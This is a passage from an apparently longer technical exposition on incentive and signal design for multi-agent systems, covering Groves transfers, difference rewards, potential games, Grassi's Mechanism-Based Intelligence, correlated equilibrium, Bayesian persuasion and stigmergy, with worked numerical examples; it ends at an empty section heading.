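In the early twentieth century, the economist Arthur Pigou proposed that anyone whose activity harms others should pay a charge equal to the harm that one more unit of it does to them. Suppose that the agents face gradually increasing damage instead of a strict capacity. When total use is T, they suffer T²/48 of damage together, so one more unit adds T/24. The best division is still 2, 4 and 6, because at that total of 12 another unit is worth 0.5 to each agent and adds 0.5 of damage.

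If the agents share the damage equally and nobody charges them, total use settles at about 20.5. At the best division, each unit an agent uses causes 0.5 of damage, and the agent bears a third of that, or 0.17. Pigou's charge adds the remaining 0.33, which is the harm to the other two agents, and the agents then choose 2, 4 and 6.

Groves transfers, named after the economist Theodore Groves, apply the same idea to reports. The agents report their values, and a planner picks the outcome with the highest reported total. Each agent then receives a transfer equal to the total value the others report for that outcome, plus or minus an amount that its own report cannot affect. Apart from that amount, each agent ends up with its own true value plus the others' reported values. The planner maximises this sum if the agent reports truthfully, so the agent can do no better than to do so, whatever the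 others report. Game theorists call this property dominant-strategy incentive compatibility.

In the most common version, the fixed amount is the best total the others could have reached without the agent. Each agent then pays exactly what its presence costs them. Without agent 1, the others would divide the 12 units as 4.8 and 7.2, for a value of 9.06. With agent 1 they get 4 and 6, worth 8.15, so agent 1 pays 0.91. In general, an agent with weight w pays

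(W − w) × ln(W/(W − w)),

where W is the sum of all weights. Agents 2 and 3 pay 1.62 and 2.08. If agent 1 claimed a weight of 3, it would receive 4.5 units, which are worth 0.81 more to it, but it would pay 1.44 more.

Agent 3 no longer gains by understating its weight either. Buying less would make its remaining units cheaper under a uniform price, but under the Groves payment it pays for each unit what the others lose by giving that unit up. The price rises from about 0.25 for the first unit to 0.5 by the sixth, and agent 3 cannot change these prices through its report. If it claims a weight of 1.85, its payment falls by 0.64 while the value of its use falls by 0.81.

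This honesty has an informational price, because the planner has to collect each agent's whole value curve.

### The score without this agent

Learning programs face a related problem even when nobody is selfish. Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, argue that rewarding each program with the whole system's score works badly in large systems, because a program can hardly detect the effect of its own actions on a score that depends on every program's actions.

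Suppose the system score is the three agents' total value minus damage of T²/48. If agent 1 cuts its use from 3 units to 2 while the others use 4 and 6, the score rises by 0.12. If agent 3's weight happens to rise from 3 to 4 in the same hour, the score rises by another 1.79, and agent 1 has little chance of learning that its own cut helped.

A difference reward removes most of this noise. The agent receives

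the system score − the score the system would have had without this agent.

Agent 3's value appears in both terms and cancels out, so in the example agent 1's reward rises by 0.12 whether or not agent 3's weight changes. Agent 1 still has the right incentive because its own action cannot affect the second term, so any action that raises its reward raises the system score by the same amount.

Wolpert and Tumer define a more general reward, the "wonderful life utility". Its second term replaces the agent's action with some fixed action, which can be no action. Removing the agent comes close to charging it for its externalities, but Wolpert and Tumer report that comparing its action with an average action almost always gives a better system score, because that leaves even less noise. They compare the design to pay in a company. Stock options give every employee a reason to help the company,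 but in a large company employees can't see how their own work affects the share price.

*Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management* (Tumer and Agogino, 2007) tested individual rewards on a harder problem, air traffic. An agent at each of several fixed points in the sky set how far apart aircraft had to be when they passed, which slowed or sped up traffic. The agents learned from rewards in a traffic simulator. Agents with individual rewards reduced congestion by up to 45 percent compared with agents that all received the system score, and by up to 67 percent compared with Monte Carlo estimation, a method the industry used at the time.

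A later version, Tumer and Agogino's *Adaptive Management of Air Traffic Flow*, also let agents delay departures and reroute aircraft, and the largest reductions grew to 80 and 85 percent. Agogino and Tumer's *Evolving Distributed Agents for Managing Air Traffic* used evolutionary search instead of learning from rewards. With 300 aircraft and two points of congestion, scoring agents by their individual effect worked 30 percent better than scoring them by the system's result. These experiments support the claim that the choice of reward matters greatly. But the largest reductions come from the most favourable cases, the traffic was simulated, and the designers of the method ran the tests.

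### One function that every agent climbs

Difference rewards and Groves transfers both give agents payoffs that form a potential game, which Monderer and Shapley defined in 1996. In a potential game, a single function of all the agents' actions, called the potential, tracks every agent's incentives. When one agent changes its action and the others don't, its payoff changes by exactly as much as the potential.

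Payoffs meet this definition if each agent receives the system score plus a term that it cannot affect, with the system score as the potential. The joint action with the highest system score is then an equilibrium, because no agent can raise the score by changing only its own action. If the agents improve their payoffs one at a time, every move raises the score, so they never return to an earlier joint action.

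A game can have a potential and still be badly designed. Without any signal, the three agents already play a potential game. Its potential is the sum of their values, which is highest at 10, 10 and 10. Payments for marginal effect help because they include the damage in the potential.

The bidding game is close to being a potential game. Johari and Tsitsiklis show that its equilibrium maximises a sum of modified values, but they note that this sum is not a potential, because a change in one agent's payoff need not match the change in the sum.

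A strict limit, which makes each agent's permitted actions depend on the others', causes a further difficulty. Under a cap of 12, (4, 4, 4) remains an equilibrium even if every agent receives the true total value as its payoff, because moving a unit from agent 1 to agent 3 takes two simultaneous changes. Li and Marden dealt with such coupled constraints by moving the limit into the payoffs, so that each agent is free to choose any action. Their *Decoupling Coupled Constraints Through Utility Design* (2014) offers two ways of doing this, which look as follows in the running example:

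- A penalty starts once total use exceeds 12. If it equals five times the square of the excess, the agents settle at 12.05 units. A steeper penalty brings them closer to 12 but never quite down to it.
- A barrier already applies below the limit and grows without bound as use approaches it. If the potential includes 0.1 × ln(12 − T), the agents settle at 11.80 and leave 0.20 units idle.

In both cases the shares stay in the proportions 1, 2 and 3. The agents in Li and Marden's design keep estimates of the total and exchange them with their neighbours, so they do not need to see the total itself. The estimates become part of the game.

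The barrier suits a circuit breaker better, but only if the agents' steps are small enough not to jump across it. Curran and Tumer (2013) argue in *Addressing Hard Constraints in the Air Traffic Problem* that difference rewards work well for soft constraints, but that an algorithm has to enforce hard constraints that agents cannot easily learn. Dividing the agents into groups made this enforcement up to 1,000 times faster than a simple version, and the result was up to 30 percent better than a greedy schedule.

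### Prices from the slope of a loss function

Mechanism-Based Intelligence, a design Grassi published in December 2025 and revised in November 2026, computes payments for marginal effect the way programmers train neural networks. A planner writes the system's loss, a number to be minimized, as a smooth function of all the agents' actions. Each agent also has a private cost, and the global loss is the system loss plus all these costs.

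In each round, the agents first act in a forward pass. In the backward pass, the planner works back through the chain of actions, using the chain rule to calculate, for each agent, how much the system loss would fall if that agent did slightly more. That figure is the agent's price per unit. The agent subtracts its own marginal cost, which it need not reveal, then does more if the result is positive and less if it is negative.

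Grassi illustrates this with an assembly line. Agent 1 makes a component of size x₁, agent 2 adds x₂, and the two should add up to a target Y. The global loss is

(x₁ + x₂ − Y)² + λx₁²,

where λ sets how expensive the first component is. Suppose the target is 10, λ is 1 and λx₁² is agent 1's private cost. If both agents start at 4, they are 2 short of the target, and the loss is 4 + 16 = 20. The planner offers both a price of 2 × 2 = 4 per unit. Agent 1's marginal cost is 8, so it loses 4 on its last unit and cuts back. Agent 2 has no cost, so it gains 4 per unit and expands. If each moves by 0.2 times its net gain, they reach 3.2 and 4.8, and the loss falls to 14.24. Repeating this leads them to 0 and 10, where the loss is zero. The planner never had to know λ.

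The revised paper proves that the negative of the global loss is an exact potential for this game. If the global loss is strictly convex, or shaped like a single bowl, the only equilibrium is the best outcome. Agents adjusting simultaneously reach it if their step size is below 2/L, where L measures how sharply the loss can bend. In the assembly line, this limit is 0.38. Choosing a safe step size therefore requires knowing an upper bound on how sharply the private costs bend, but not the costs themselves.

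Agents that jump straight to their best response can do worse than agents that take small steps. Suppose three agents with negligible costs each produce 2 units towards a shared target of 12. Each sees the gap of 6 and adds 6 units, so together they overshoot by 12. If they keep correcting this way, the error doubles every round. Grassi notes that best responses converge if the agents take turns.

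The design also allows for agents that weigh the effort of thinking against what they gain. Such an agent stops adjusting when another step is no longer worth the effort. With a step of 0.2 and an effort penalty of 0.05 per round, it would stop once its net gain per unit fell to 0.5 or less. The system then settles near the best outcome, and closer to it if the penalty is smaller.

Grassi tested the design in simulations and compared it with free-riding, in which each agent bears its own cost and an equal share of the system loss. (In the running example, free-riding led to a total of 20.5.) With 100 identical agents, the loss under free-riding was 9.1 times the loss under the design. With five different producers in a simplified electricity market, it was 1.6 times as high. When the loss function had several local minima, the agents reached one that was 45 percent better than free-riding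 but 62 percent above the true minimum. Free-riding is a weak baseline, so these figures don't show how the design would compare with an ordinary price.

The work per round grew almost in proportion to the number of agents, up to ten million. But for losses that depend on the sum of the agents' actions, the number of rounds also grew roughly in proportion. When all agents move together, the sum changes by the step size times the number of agents, so the step has to shrink as agents join. Going from 100 to 10,000 agents therefore multiplies both the work per round and the number of rounds by about 100, and the total work by about 10,000.

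### What the revision withdrew

The first version made stronger claims:

| Subject | December 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility | Best response to the others' actions, so a Nash equilibrium |
| Convergence | To the best outcome, even with costly effort | To the best outcome if effort is free, otherwise near it |
| Private costs | Hidden costs raise the loss by up to 30 percent | No loss at equilibrium |
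| Scale | Linear, feasible up to ten billion agents | Linear per round, tested up to ten million, with more rounds needed |
| Rival method | 50 times as fast as a standard reinforcement-learning method | Comparison kept only as an illustration outside the paper |

The assembly line example refutes the claim about dominant strategies. A dominant strategy is best whatever the others do, but agent 2 should produce 6 if agent 1 produces 4, and 10 if agent 1 produces nothing. Groves transfers make honest *reports* dominant because a planner calculates the outcome after everyone has reported. In Grassi's design the agents choose *actions*, and an agent's best action depends on what the others are doing.

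The first version's formulas also contained an error that affects its claim of guaranteed alignment. They treated the slope of the loss as the agent's whole payment instead of a price per unit. Taken literally, they pay agent 2 twice the remaining gap, so it would earn most by producing as little as possible. The proof avoided this problem by integrating the slope, but it subtracted the agent's private cost from a loss that already included it. For a single agent with a target of 12 and a cost of x², the best output is 6, but an agent that counts its cost twice would choose 4. In the revision, the price comes from the system loss alone and the agent subtracts its cost once.

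The first version also stated that strictly convex private costs would make the overall loss convex. The revision corrects this, because interactions between the agents' actions can add local minima.

The revision makes a stronger claim about private costs than the first version did. The earlier loss of up to 30 percent arose because the planner tried to price the agents' costs itself. When the agents subtract their own costs, the planner's ignorance of those costs does no harm at equilibrium. In the revised tests, the loss rose by 33 percent when the planner still priced the costs itself and underestimated one of them threefold.

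Grassi also checked the revised arguments in Lean, a proof-checking program, assuming several standard mathematical results. This makes an error like the double-counted cost unlikely, but the theorem still applies only to agents that fit its premises.

### Who must know, and who must pay

Payments for marginal effect require somebody to know the effect, whereas a posted price for a strict capacity requires only total use and the limit. Pigou's charge requires the damage function. If the signal-setter in the running example believes that damage is half its true size, and the agents bear only the charge, they respond perfectly to the wrong objective and settle at 17 units instead of 12. A difference reward requires a model to calculate how the system would have done without each agent, and Mechanism-Based Intelligence requires a smooth formula for the whole loss.

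The payments also do not necessarily add up to zero. In the running example, the three agents pay a total of 4.61 under the Groves rule, and this money has to leave the group. If the planner instead returned it in equal shares, agent 1's refund would depend on its own report, because that report affects what the others pay. Its best report would then rise from 1 to about 1.7.

A refund that depends only on the *other* agents' reports would keep everyone honest, but no set of such refunds returns exactly the whole sum here. The three payments add up to a sum containing the term 2W ln W, which depends on all three weights jointly and cannot be split into parts that each leave one agent out. The economists Green and Laffont proved more generally in the 1970s that if agents may have any values at all, no rule can always choose the best outcome while making honesty a dominant strategy and balancing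 its budget.

Designers can balance the budget if they accept a weaker guarantee, that honesty is best on average when the others are honest, but some agents may then not want to take part. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit both, no rule can secure every worthwhile trade unless it has an outside subsidy or forces somebody to take part. Suppose the object is worth 0 to the seller and 20 to the buyer. To keep both honest under the Groves rule, each must receive the full gain of 20, but the trade creates only 20 in total, so somebody else must supply the other 20. The one-in-twelve chance of a missed sale in Myerson's earlier example results from doing without that subsidy. A permit sale between agents 1 and 3 is the same kind of trade if neither knows the other's weight.

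The revised Mechanism-Based Intelligence inherits the unbalanced budget, as Grassi acknowledges. This may matter little inside one company, where a planner can give programs points to maximise instead of money. Between firms, the payments are real money, and somebody has to cover any deficit or receive any surplus.

Grassi also leaves open whether agents can profit by manipulating the rounds before equilibrium. The proofs assume that an agent cannot influence the second term of its payoff, which is true within a single round. Over many rounds, the agent can influence it, because the term depends on the actions of other agents, who react to what the agent did earlier.

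An agent can gain this way under the difference reward. With damage of T²/48, agent 3 earns 3.13 at the best division. If it commits to 6.9 units, the other two see higher damage and cut their combined use from 6 to 5.7. Agent 3's reward rises to 3.16, total use rises to 12.6 and the system score falls from 5.84 to 5.80. The gain is small, but it goes to the agent that refuses to follow the adjustment rule. An agent whose reward was the full system score would gain nothing from this, because no commitment can raise the score above its maximum. Several agents could also agree to manipulate the signal together, a danger discussed in a later section on learning agents.

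## Signals that carry no payment

The signals discussed so far change an agent's payoff or the actions open to it. A traffic light instead prevents collisions by changing what each driver expects the other drivers to do.

### A crossing with room for one

Two drivers reach a crossing at the same moment. A driver who goes alone gains 5, and a driver who waits gets 0. If both go, each loses 10. The limit is that only one may go at a time.

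The limit holds if one driver always goes and the other always waits, and neither then gains by changing. But there are two equilibria of this kind, and identical drivers have no way to choose between them. Suppose instead that both behave alike and go with probability q. Going then pays on average

5 × (1 − q) − 10 × q = 5 − 15q,

while waiting pays 0. A driver is willing to mix the two only if they pay the same, so q = 1/3. The drivers collide with probability 1/9 and both wait with probability 4/9. Each has an expected payoff of 0, as if the crossing were closed.

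Now add a light that shows green to one driver and red to the other, with equal chances for each.

| Light | What the other driver does | Payoff from obeying | Payoff from disobeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Waits | 5 | 0 |
| Red | Goes | 0 | −10 |

Obeying is best in both cases. There are no collisions, and each driver earns 2.5 on average. The payoffs are the same as before, and a driver who ran a red light would still gain 5 if the other driver waited. Drivers stop at red because they expect the other driver to go.

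### Correlated equilibrium

*Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Aumann, 1974) introduced the general idea behind the traffic light. In the version used in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987), chance draws a joint action from a distribution that everyone knows, and each agent learns only its own part, as a suggestion. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by departing from its suggestions while the others follow theirs.

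Let p(a, s) be the probability that an agent receives suggestion a while the others receive suggestions s, and let u(a, s) be its payoff if everyone obeys. For every agent, every suggestion a and every alternative action b, the obedience conditions require that

the sum over all s of p(a, s) × (u(a, s) − u(b, s)) ≥ 0.

This sum divided by the total probability of suggestion a is the agent's average gain from obeying, given what it can infer from its own suggestion about the other agents' suggestions.

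Many lights other than the simple one pass this test. Suppose that both drivers get a red light with probability y, so that slow cars can clear the crossing, and that each gets the only green light with probability (1 − y)/2. A driver who runs a red light gains 5 if the other light is also red and loses 10 if it is green. Drivers will therefore obey only if 5y ≤ 10 × (1 − y)/2, or y ≤ 1/2. This works only if the drivers cannot see each other's lights. If they could, a driver who saw two red lights and expected the other to wait would go.

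Private suggestions can also achieve more than a public coin toss. In an example of Aumann's, two agents each choose between two actions, which can be read as taking a small or a large share of a resource. If both take the small share, each gets 6. If only one takes the large share, it gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both take the large share, neither gets anything. Tossing a public coin to decide who takes the large share gives each agent 4.5 on average, less than the 4.67 each gets in the symmetric equilibrium without a signal.

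Suppose a device picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both agents take a small share, only agent 1 takes a large share, or only agent 2 does. It tells each agent only that agent's own suggestion. An agent told "small" knows that the other is equally likely to have been told "small" or "large", so it expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from taking a large share. An agent told "large" knows that the other will take a small share, so it gets 7 by obeying instead of 6. Both therefore obey, and each earns 5 on average. If the device revealed both suggestions, the agents would no longer obey when both were told "small", because each could gain by switching to "large".

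The device can be whatever private information the agents act on, rather than a physical object. Aumann proved in 1987 that agents' actions form a correlated equilibrium if the agents have the same prior beliefs and it is common knowledge that each maximises its expected payoff given its information. Common prior beliefs are a strong assumption, especially for agents from different designers.

### The unit that no price could assign

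A public coin also helps the two agents who each valued a whole unit at 5. Under the price rule, they always took it or declined it together. If agent 1 takes the unit on heads and agent 2 takes it on tails, exactly one of them has it in every round. The total value is 5, the best possible, and each agent expects 2.5. The same coin works with a capacity of 1.5, where there was a duality gap. It cannot cause oscillations because its result does not depend on earlier demand.

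The coin toss still works only if there is a penalty for clashing. If agents who both try to take the unit just get nothing, the loser of the toss has no reason to hold back. A charge of 1 per attempt can't settle which agent takes the unit, but it gives the loser that reason. The winner still gains 4, while a loser who tried anyway would be charged 1 and get nothing.

A coin works less well when the agents value the unit differently. If one agent valued it at 5 and the other at 4, the coin would produce an average value of 4.5, while any price between 4 and 5 would produce 5.

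### Learning to use a meaningless signal

Drivers already know what red and green lights mean. *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (Cigler and Faltings, 2014), by contrast, shows how agents can learn to use a signal that has no meaning at first, such as the decimal part of a share price.

In their problem, N agents want to transmit over C radio channels, where C is at most N. If several agents use the same channel, all their transmissions fail and waste power. In each round, every agent sees the same random number, which can take K values. Each agent keeps a table that lists, for each value, either a channel to use or an instruction to stay quiet. At first the table contains only randomly chosen channels. The agent then revises the entry for the current value as follows:

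- After a successful transmission, it keeps the entry.
- After a collision, it changes the entry to "quiet" with probability p and otherwise keeps it.
- If the entry is "quiet", the agent listens to a random channel. If that channel is free, the agent enters it in the table for the next time the value appears.

Suppose three agents share one channel and p is 1/2. When a value first appears, all three transmit and collide. On average, the value has to appear 2.8 times before only one agent transmits. That agent then keeps the channel for that value, and the others hear that the channel is busy and stay quiet.

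The method is fast because each collision removes, on average, a fraction p of the agents still competing, so the time until at most one is left grows only with the logarithm of N. Sometimes all the remaining agents drop out at once and start again, but the chance of ending with exactly one is always greater than 1 − p. Cigler and Faltings prove that, for many channels and signal values, the expected time is polynomial in C and K. The result is a correlated equilibrium, since a quiet agent that transmitted would only cause a collision.

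The signal makes the outcome fairer because chance picks the winners separately for each value. With only one value, the same agents would win forever. Once the agents have settled, the fairness index used earlier for two senders, extended to N agents, is

C × K / (C × K + N − C).

For three agents and one channel, the fairness score is 0.33 when the signal has one possible value, 0.6 with three and 0.9 with 18. More values make the outcome fairer but take longer to learn.

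In simulations with 32 agents, throughput held up well until agents saw a wrong signal value about 10 percent of the time. False reports about collisions and free channels had a greater effect, with throughput dropping sharply at an error rate of about 1 percent. In a test of newcomers, a quarter of the agents started together and the rest joined one by one, all sharing one channel. When newcomers tried to transmit at every signal value, the last quarter to arrive ended up with about 4.5 times the throughput of the first. If they instead held back in proportion to the number of agents already there, the last quarter got only about a fifth as much as the first.

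Wang and colleagues implemented the method in a real wireless network in 2011, using the transmitted data packets as the signal. According to Cigler and Faltings, throughput was two to three times that of ALOHA, in which agents transmit at random and at best about 37 percent of transmissions succeed.

### A shared random signal in reinforcement learning

Programs that learn by trial and error from rewards, a method called reinforcement learning, face a similar difficulty when they train together but act separately. A traffic light lets each of two drivers go half the time but never both at once. Programs that choose independently cannot reproduce this pattern. If each went with probability 1/2, they would collide a quarter of the time.

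Chen, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Signal Instructed Coordination in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, give every agent the same random list of numbers at the start of each episode. They prove that agents who share such a signal can match any pattern of joint actions that a central controller could produce. The proof assigns a signal value to each joint action and assumes that every agent sees the full state and follows the signal. A controller can vary its probabilities with the state, but the signal is drawn the same way in every state. A continuous signal can still match the controller's probabilities, because agents can divide its range differently in each state.

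The signal contains no information about the task, so agents may learn to ignore it during training. Chen and colleagues therefore reward high mutual information between the signal and the agents' joint action. Mutual information measures how much seeing the actions reduces uncertainty about the signal. At the crossing, it is one bit if both drivers obey the light, because their actions reveal which of them had green, and zero if they ignore the light. In practice, an extra neural network estimates the signal from the state and the agents' internal activity, and training penalises its errors.

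The first test was a variant of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two agents. Each agent chose one of two actions, and each of the four combinations a team could produce counted as a different move. The best strategy was to play three of the moves equally often and never the fourth, but teammates who choose independently cannot do this. After training, the agents had divided the signal's range into three zones of about equal probability, one for each good move. In a longer version of the game, a team without the signal lost on average to a team with it.

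The gains were smaller in a simulated chase between predators and prey. Chen and colleagues added the signal to an existing training method called MADDPG and let the resulting predators chase ordinary MADDPG prey:

| Predators | Score, two against two | Score, four against four |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG alone | 3.07 ± 0.65 | 41.3 ± 3.9 |
| With the signal but no reward for using it | 3.14 ± 0.56 | 39.6 ± 6.6 |
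| With the signal and the reward | 3.32 ± 0.47 | 42.2 ± 4.7 |

The differences are smaller than the spread of the results. When Chen and colleagues added the signal to another method, COMA, the predators' score against COMA prey fell from 7.38 to 6.35 with two on each side but rose from 21.8 to 25.3 with four. These results only weakly support their claim of consistent improvement. The difference was clearer in 10,000 games that all began from the same position, where predators caught prey 3,806 times with the signal and 3,068 times without it.

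Agents can also reach correlated equilibria without an added signal. In Hart and Mas-Colell's 2000 method, each agent switches actions in proportion to how much better the alternatives would have done in the past. The overall pattern of play then approaches the set of correlated equilibria. When Cigler and Faltings tried this method on their channel problem, it always settled on an efficient outcome in which the same agents kept the channels permanently. Later research has extended this kind of learning to games with several stages. *“Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies”* (Forges and Ray, 2024), a review of Aumann's idea after fifty years, cites work of this kind from 2022.

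### When obedience fails

A driver with a green light should go only if the other driver is likely enough to stop. If the other driver stops at red with probability r, the expected payoff from going is 15r − 10, which is positive only when r is above 2/3. If drivers believe r is lower than that, the light has no effect, even if it works perfectly.

Laboratory experiments suggest that people follow good suggestions often but not always. Forges and Ray describe a study by Duffy and Feltovich, using a game much like the crossing, in which participants followed about 75 percent of suggestions that met the obedience conditions and 53 percent of those that did not. At the crossing, 75 percent obedience would be enough to make obeying worthwhile, but not enough to protect the limit. If drivers obeyed either light 75 percent of the time, the probability of a collision would be 0.75 × 0.25, or 19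 percent, compared with 11 percent without a light. Real drivers might obey more often because they have more to lose than the participants did. Another experiment in the review found that people follow suggestions less often when they have less to lose by ignoring them.

Everyone must also see the same signal. If each driver misreads the light 10 percent of the time, independently of the other, they collide 9 percent of the time, even though obeying is still the best choice for each. In *On the coordination efficiency of strategic multi-agent robotic teams*, Vasconcelos and Touri (2023) study robots that each receive a separate noisy reading of a task's difficulty and decide whether to join in. They derive an upper limit on how well the robots can coordinate at a given noise level, whatever decision rules the robots use. They also show that robots in equilibrium may coordinate less well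 than robots that treat their best estimate as the truth, even though the equilibrium gives a higher expected payoff.

A suggestion cannot restrain an agent whose best action is the same whatever the others do. Aumann illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma in which two agents get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. If a coin flip decided which agent defected while the other cooperated, each would get 3 on average, more than they get by both cooperating. But the agent told to cooperate would get 0 by obeying and 1 by defecting, so it would defect.

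The three agents sharing 12 units face the same problem, since each does best by taking 10 units regardless of what the others do. Announcing the division (2, 4, 6) therefore doesn't change how much they take. The announcement would work if a circuit breaker cut off all three whenever the total exceeded 12, because an agent that expected the others to keep to their shares would lose everything by taking more than its own. As under a strict cap, many divisions would be equilibria, and the announcement would select one of them.

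An agent that keeps disobeying can sometimes gain from it, even when a single violation would leave it worse off. If one driver always goes, the other eventually learns to wait, and the first earns 5 each time instead of 2.5. Cigler and Faltings call this a "bully" strategy and assume that their agents are willing to cooperate. For selfish agents, they propose in a separate paper to lower the payoff from using the resource until agents are indifferent between using it and yielding.

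### Senders with aims of their own

A sender who knows something that affects agents' payoffs can influence the agents by choosing what to reveal, whereas a traffic light's draw is unrelated to anything the drivers want to know. Economists call the study of such choices information design. Forges and Ray describe Bergemann and Morris's version of correlated equilibrium, which covers this case. In it, a mediator who knows the true state of the world recommends an action to each agent, and the recommendations must again satisfy obedience conditions.

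The simplest case, with one sender and one receiver, is called Bayesian persuasion. Suppose a road is equally likely to be clear or blocked, and a driver who takes it gains 5 if it is clear and loses 10 if it is blocked. Without further information, the driver stays away, because taking the road would lose 2.5 on average. The road's operator can see whether it is clear and earns money from every car. The operator commits to recommending the road whenever it is clear and half the time when it is blocked.

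A driver who receives the recommendation knows there is a 2/3 probability that the road is clear. The expected payoff from taking the road is 5 × 2/3 − 10 × 1/3 = 0, so the driver has no reason to refuse. If the driver follows every recommendation, the operator gets a car on the road 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if it always revealed whether the road was clear. The driver gains nothing on average from the operator's information and enters the road half the time when it is blocked.

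## Traces left in a shared environment

Walkers who cross a meadow flatten the grass a little, and later walkers tend to follow the flattened line until a path appears. None of them sends a message or plans a route. This kind of coordination is called stigmergy, a term the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced in 1959 to explain how termites build. It comes from the Greek words for "goad" and "work".

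### Deposit, response and evaporation

Theraulaz and Bonabeau write in *A Brief History of Stigmergy* that each insect in a colony seems to work alone, yet the result looks coordinated. Grassé's explanation was that the half-built nest guides the builders. His termites first drop soil pellets at random. The pellets contain a pheromone, a chemical that affects how other members of the species behave, and its scent makes other workers more likely to drop pellets nearby. Once a heap reaches a critical size, it attracts more and more pellets and a pillar rises. If there are too few workers, the scent disappears between visits and no pillar forms.

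In this account, agents leave a deposit that changes how they respond when they meet it and that evaporates unless they renew it. The deposit need not be chemical. Stigmergic Systems' *Introduction to stigmergy* reports that Owen Holland and Chris Melhuish include any change to the environment that lasts long enough to affect later behaviour, such as ruts in a muddy track, which steer a car's wheels whatever the driver intends.

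Biologists still disagree about which traces termites follow. In *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites*, Facchini, Rathery and colleagues (2024) gave termites pheromone-free pellets on a damp clay disk with two small pillars. The termites picked up pellets all over the disk but dropped them mainly on the tips of the pillars and around the disk's edge. When a thin wall replaced the pillars, they concentrated on the ends of its top edge in 7 of 11 experiments. Water evaporates fastest from these places, so the shape and dampness of the nest may guide the termites without a special building scent.

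An agent that follows traces has no plan to check them against. Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe Smith's 1978 experiment on a solitary wasp that builds a mud funnel over its nest hole in five stages, with each finished stage triggering the next. When Smith made a hole in the neck of a partly built funnel, the wasp responded as it would to a new nest hole and built a second funnel on top of the first.

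### Why a trail should fade

Argentine ants connect their nests with scent trails that at first include many redundant routes. *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects* describes how evaporation removes the extra routes. Longer routes take more time to walk, so ants pass over them less often and their scent fades first.

Suppose ten ants have used a long path to some food for twenty rounds, each adding one unit of scent per round. Half the scent evaporates each round, so the trail has settled at 20 units. A path half as long then opens, and a few explorers mark it with 5 units. The ants then divide between the paths in proportion to the scent. Those on the short path make twice as many trips, so each adds two units per round.

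At first only 20 percent of the ants take the short path. More than half take it after four rounds, and 89 percent after ten. Without evaporation, the long path would start with 200 units of scent, and under 4 percent of the ants would take the short path after ten rounds. The short path would need almost 1,200 rounds to attract half of them. Evaporation makes the scent reflect recent traffic, so the ants' earlier preference weakens when a better option appears.

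Scent can also fade too fast. Theraulaz and Bonabeau point out that when food is far away, the scent can fade before the next ant arrives, and the trail disappears. The right rate of fading depends on the task. *A locally-blazed ant trail achieves efficient collective navigation despite limited information* contrasts ordinary trails, which can last several days, with the short-lived marks that ants lay around a load they are carrying together. These marks affect the load's movement only locally.

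In simulations of nest building, changing only the evaporation rate reproduces the different nests of three ant species, but many such models rely on untested assumptions, according to the review *Modern termites inherited the potential of collective construction from their common ancestor*. Evaporation rates are often unknown, and *Fermat's Principle of Least Time Predicts Refraction of Ant Trails*, a study of little fire ants, recommends measuring them on different surfaces.

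A fading mark could restrain agents as well as attract them. Suppose the three agents sharing 12 units leave a mark and treat its strength as a price. Each unit of use adds 1/240 to the mark, and a tenth of it fades each round, so it settles at total use divided by 24. The agents then take the intended 12 units at a price of 0.5. But if all their weights rise by half, they settle at 14.7 units. The total does not return to 12 because the mark can hold steady at any level of use.

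### A stored state that brings agents together

*Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems*, which Grassi published in March 2026, models an environment that records a mismatch between agents instead of their total activity. In its simplest version, two agents choose amounts x₁ and x₂, and the environment stores a number S. Each round,

new S = (1 − γ) × S + β × (x₁ − x₂)

new x₁ = x₁ − 2ηβS

new x₂ = x₂ + 2ηβS.

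Here γ is the fraction of the stored number that fades each round, β sets how strongly the environment and the agents affect each other, and η sets how far an agent moves in response to a push. Each agent receives only its own push, −2βS for agent 1 and +2βS for agent 2, and does not observe S or the other agent's amount. Because the push in this small model is just S times a constant, an agent that knew β could work out S, but it still could not see the other agent's amount.

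Suppose the agents start at 8 and 4, with S at zero, β = 0.5, η = 0.25 and γ = 0.5. The last column shows the gap x₁ − x₂ if nothing fades.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | S | Gap | Gap without decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 8.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 7.50 | 4.50 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 5.25 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 2.25 | 0.00 | −1.75 |
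| 5 | 5.44 | 6.56 | 1.13 | −1.13 | −4.75 |
| 6 | 5.16 | 6.84 | 0.00 | −1.69 | −7.31 |

In round 4 the agents agree, but S is still 2.25 and pushes them past each other. With decay, the swings shrink and both agents approach 6.

To find out when this happens in general, let d be the gap. Subtracting the rule for agent 2 from the rule for agent 1 gives

new d = d − 4ηβS.

The system now has two variables, S and d. Its Jacobian is the table of how much each new value changes when an old value rises by one unit:

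| | Old S | Old d |
|---|---|---|
| New S | 1 − γ | β |
| New d | −4ηβ | 1 |

The sum of the diagonal entries, called the trace, is 2 − γ. The determinant, the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two, is

1 − γ + 4ηβ².

A system of this kind returns to zero from any starting point exactly when its determinant is below 1 and its trace, ignoring the sign, is below 1 plus the determinant. The trace always passes, because 1 plus the determinant exceeds it by 4ηβ². The determinant passes if

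4ηβ² < γ,

which is Grassi's stability condition. The memory must fade faster than the agents and the environment amplify each other's reactions. In the example, 4ηβ² is 0.25 and γ is 0.5.

Close to the threshold, the system recovers slowly from a disturbance. The swings in the example halve about every five rounds. With a larger β, such that 4ηβ² was 0.49, halving them would take about 138 rounds. Grassi suggests watching for three warnings that coordination is about to fail: this slowdown, growing variation in the gap, and growing similarity between one round's gap and the next. An operator could measure these signs without knowing β.

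### A shadow price that decays

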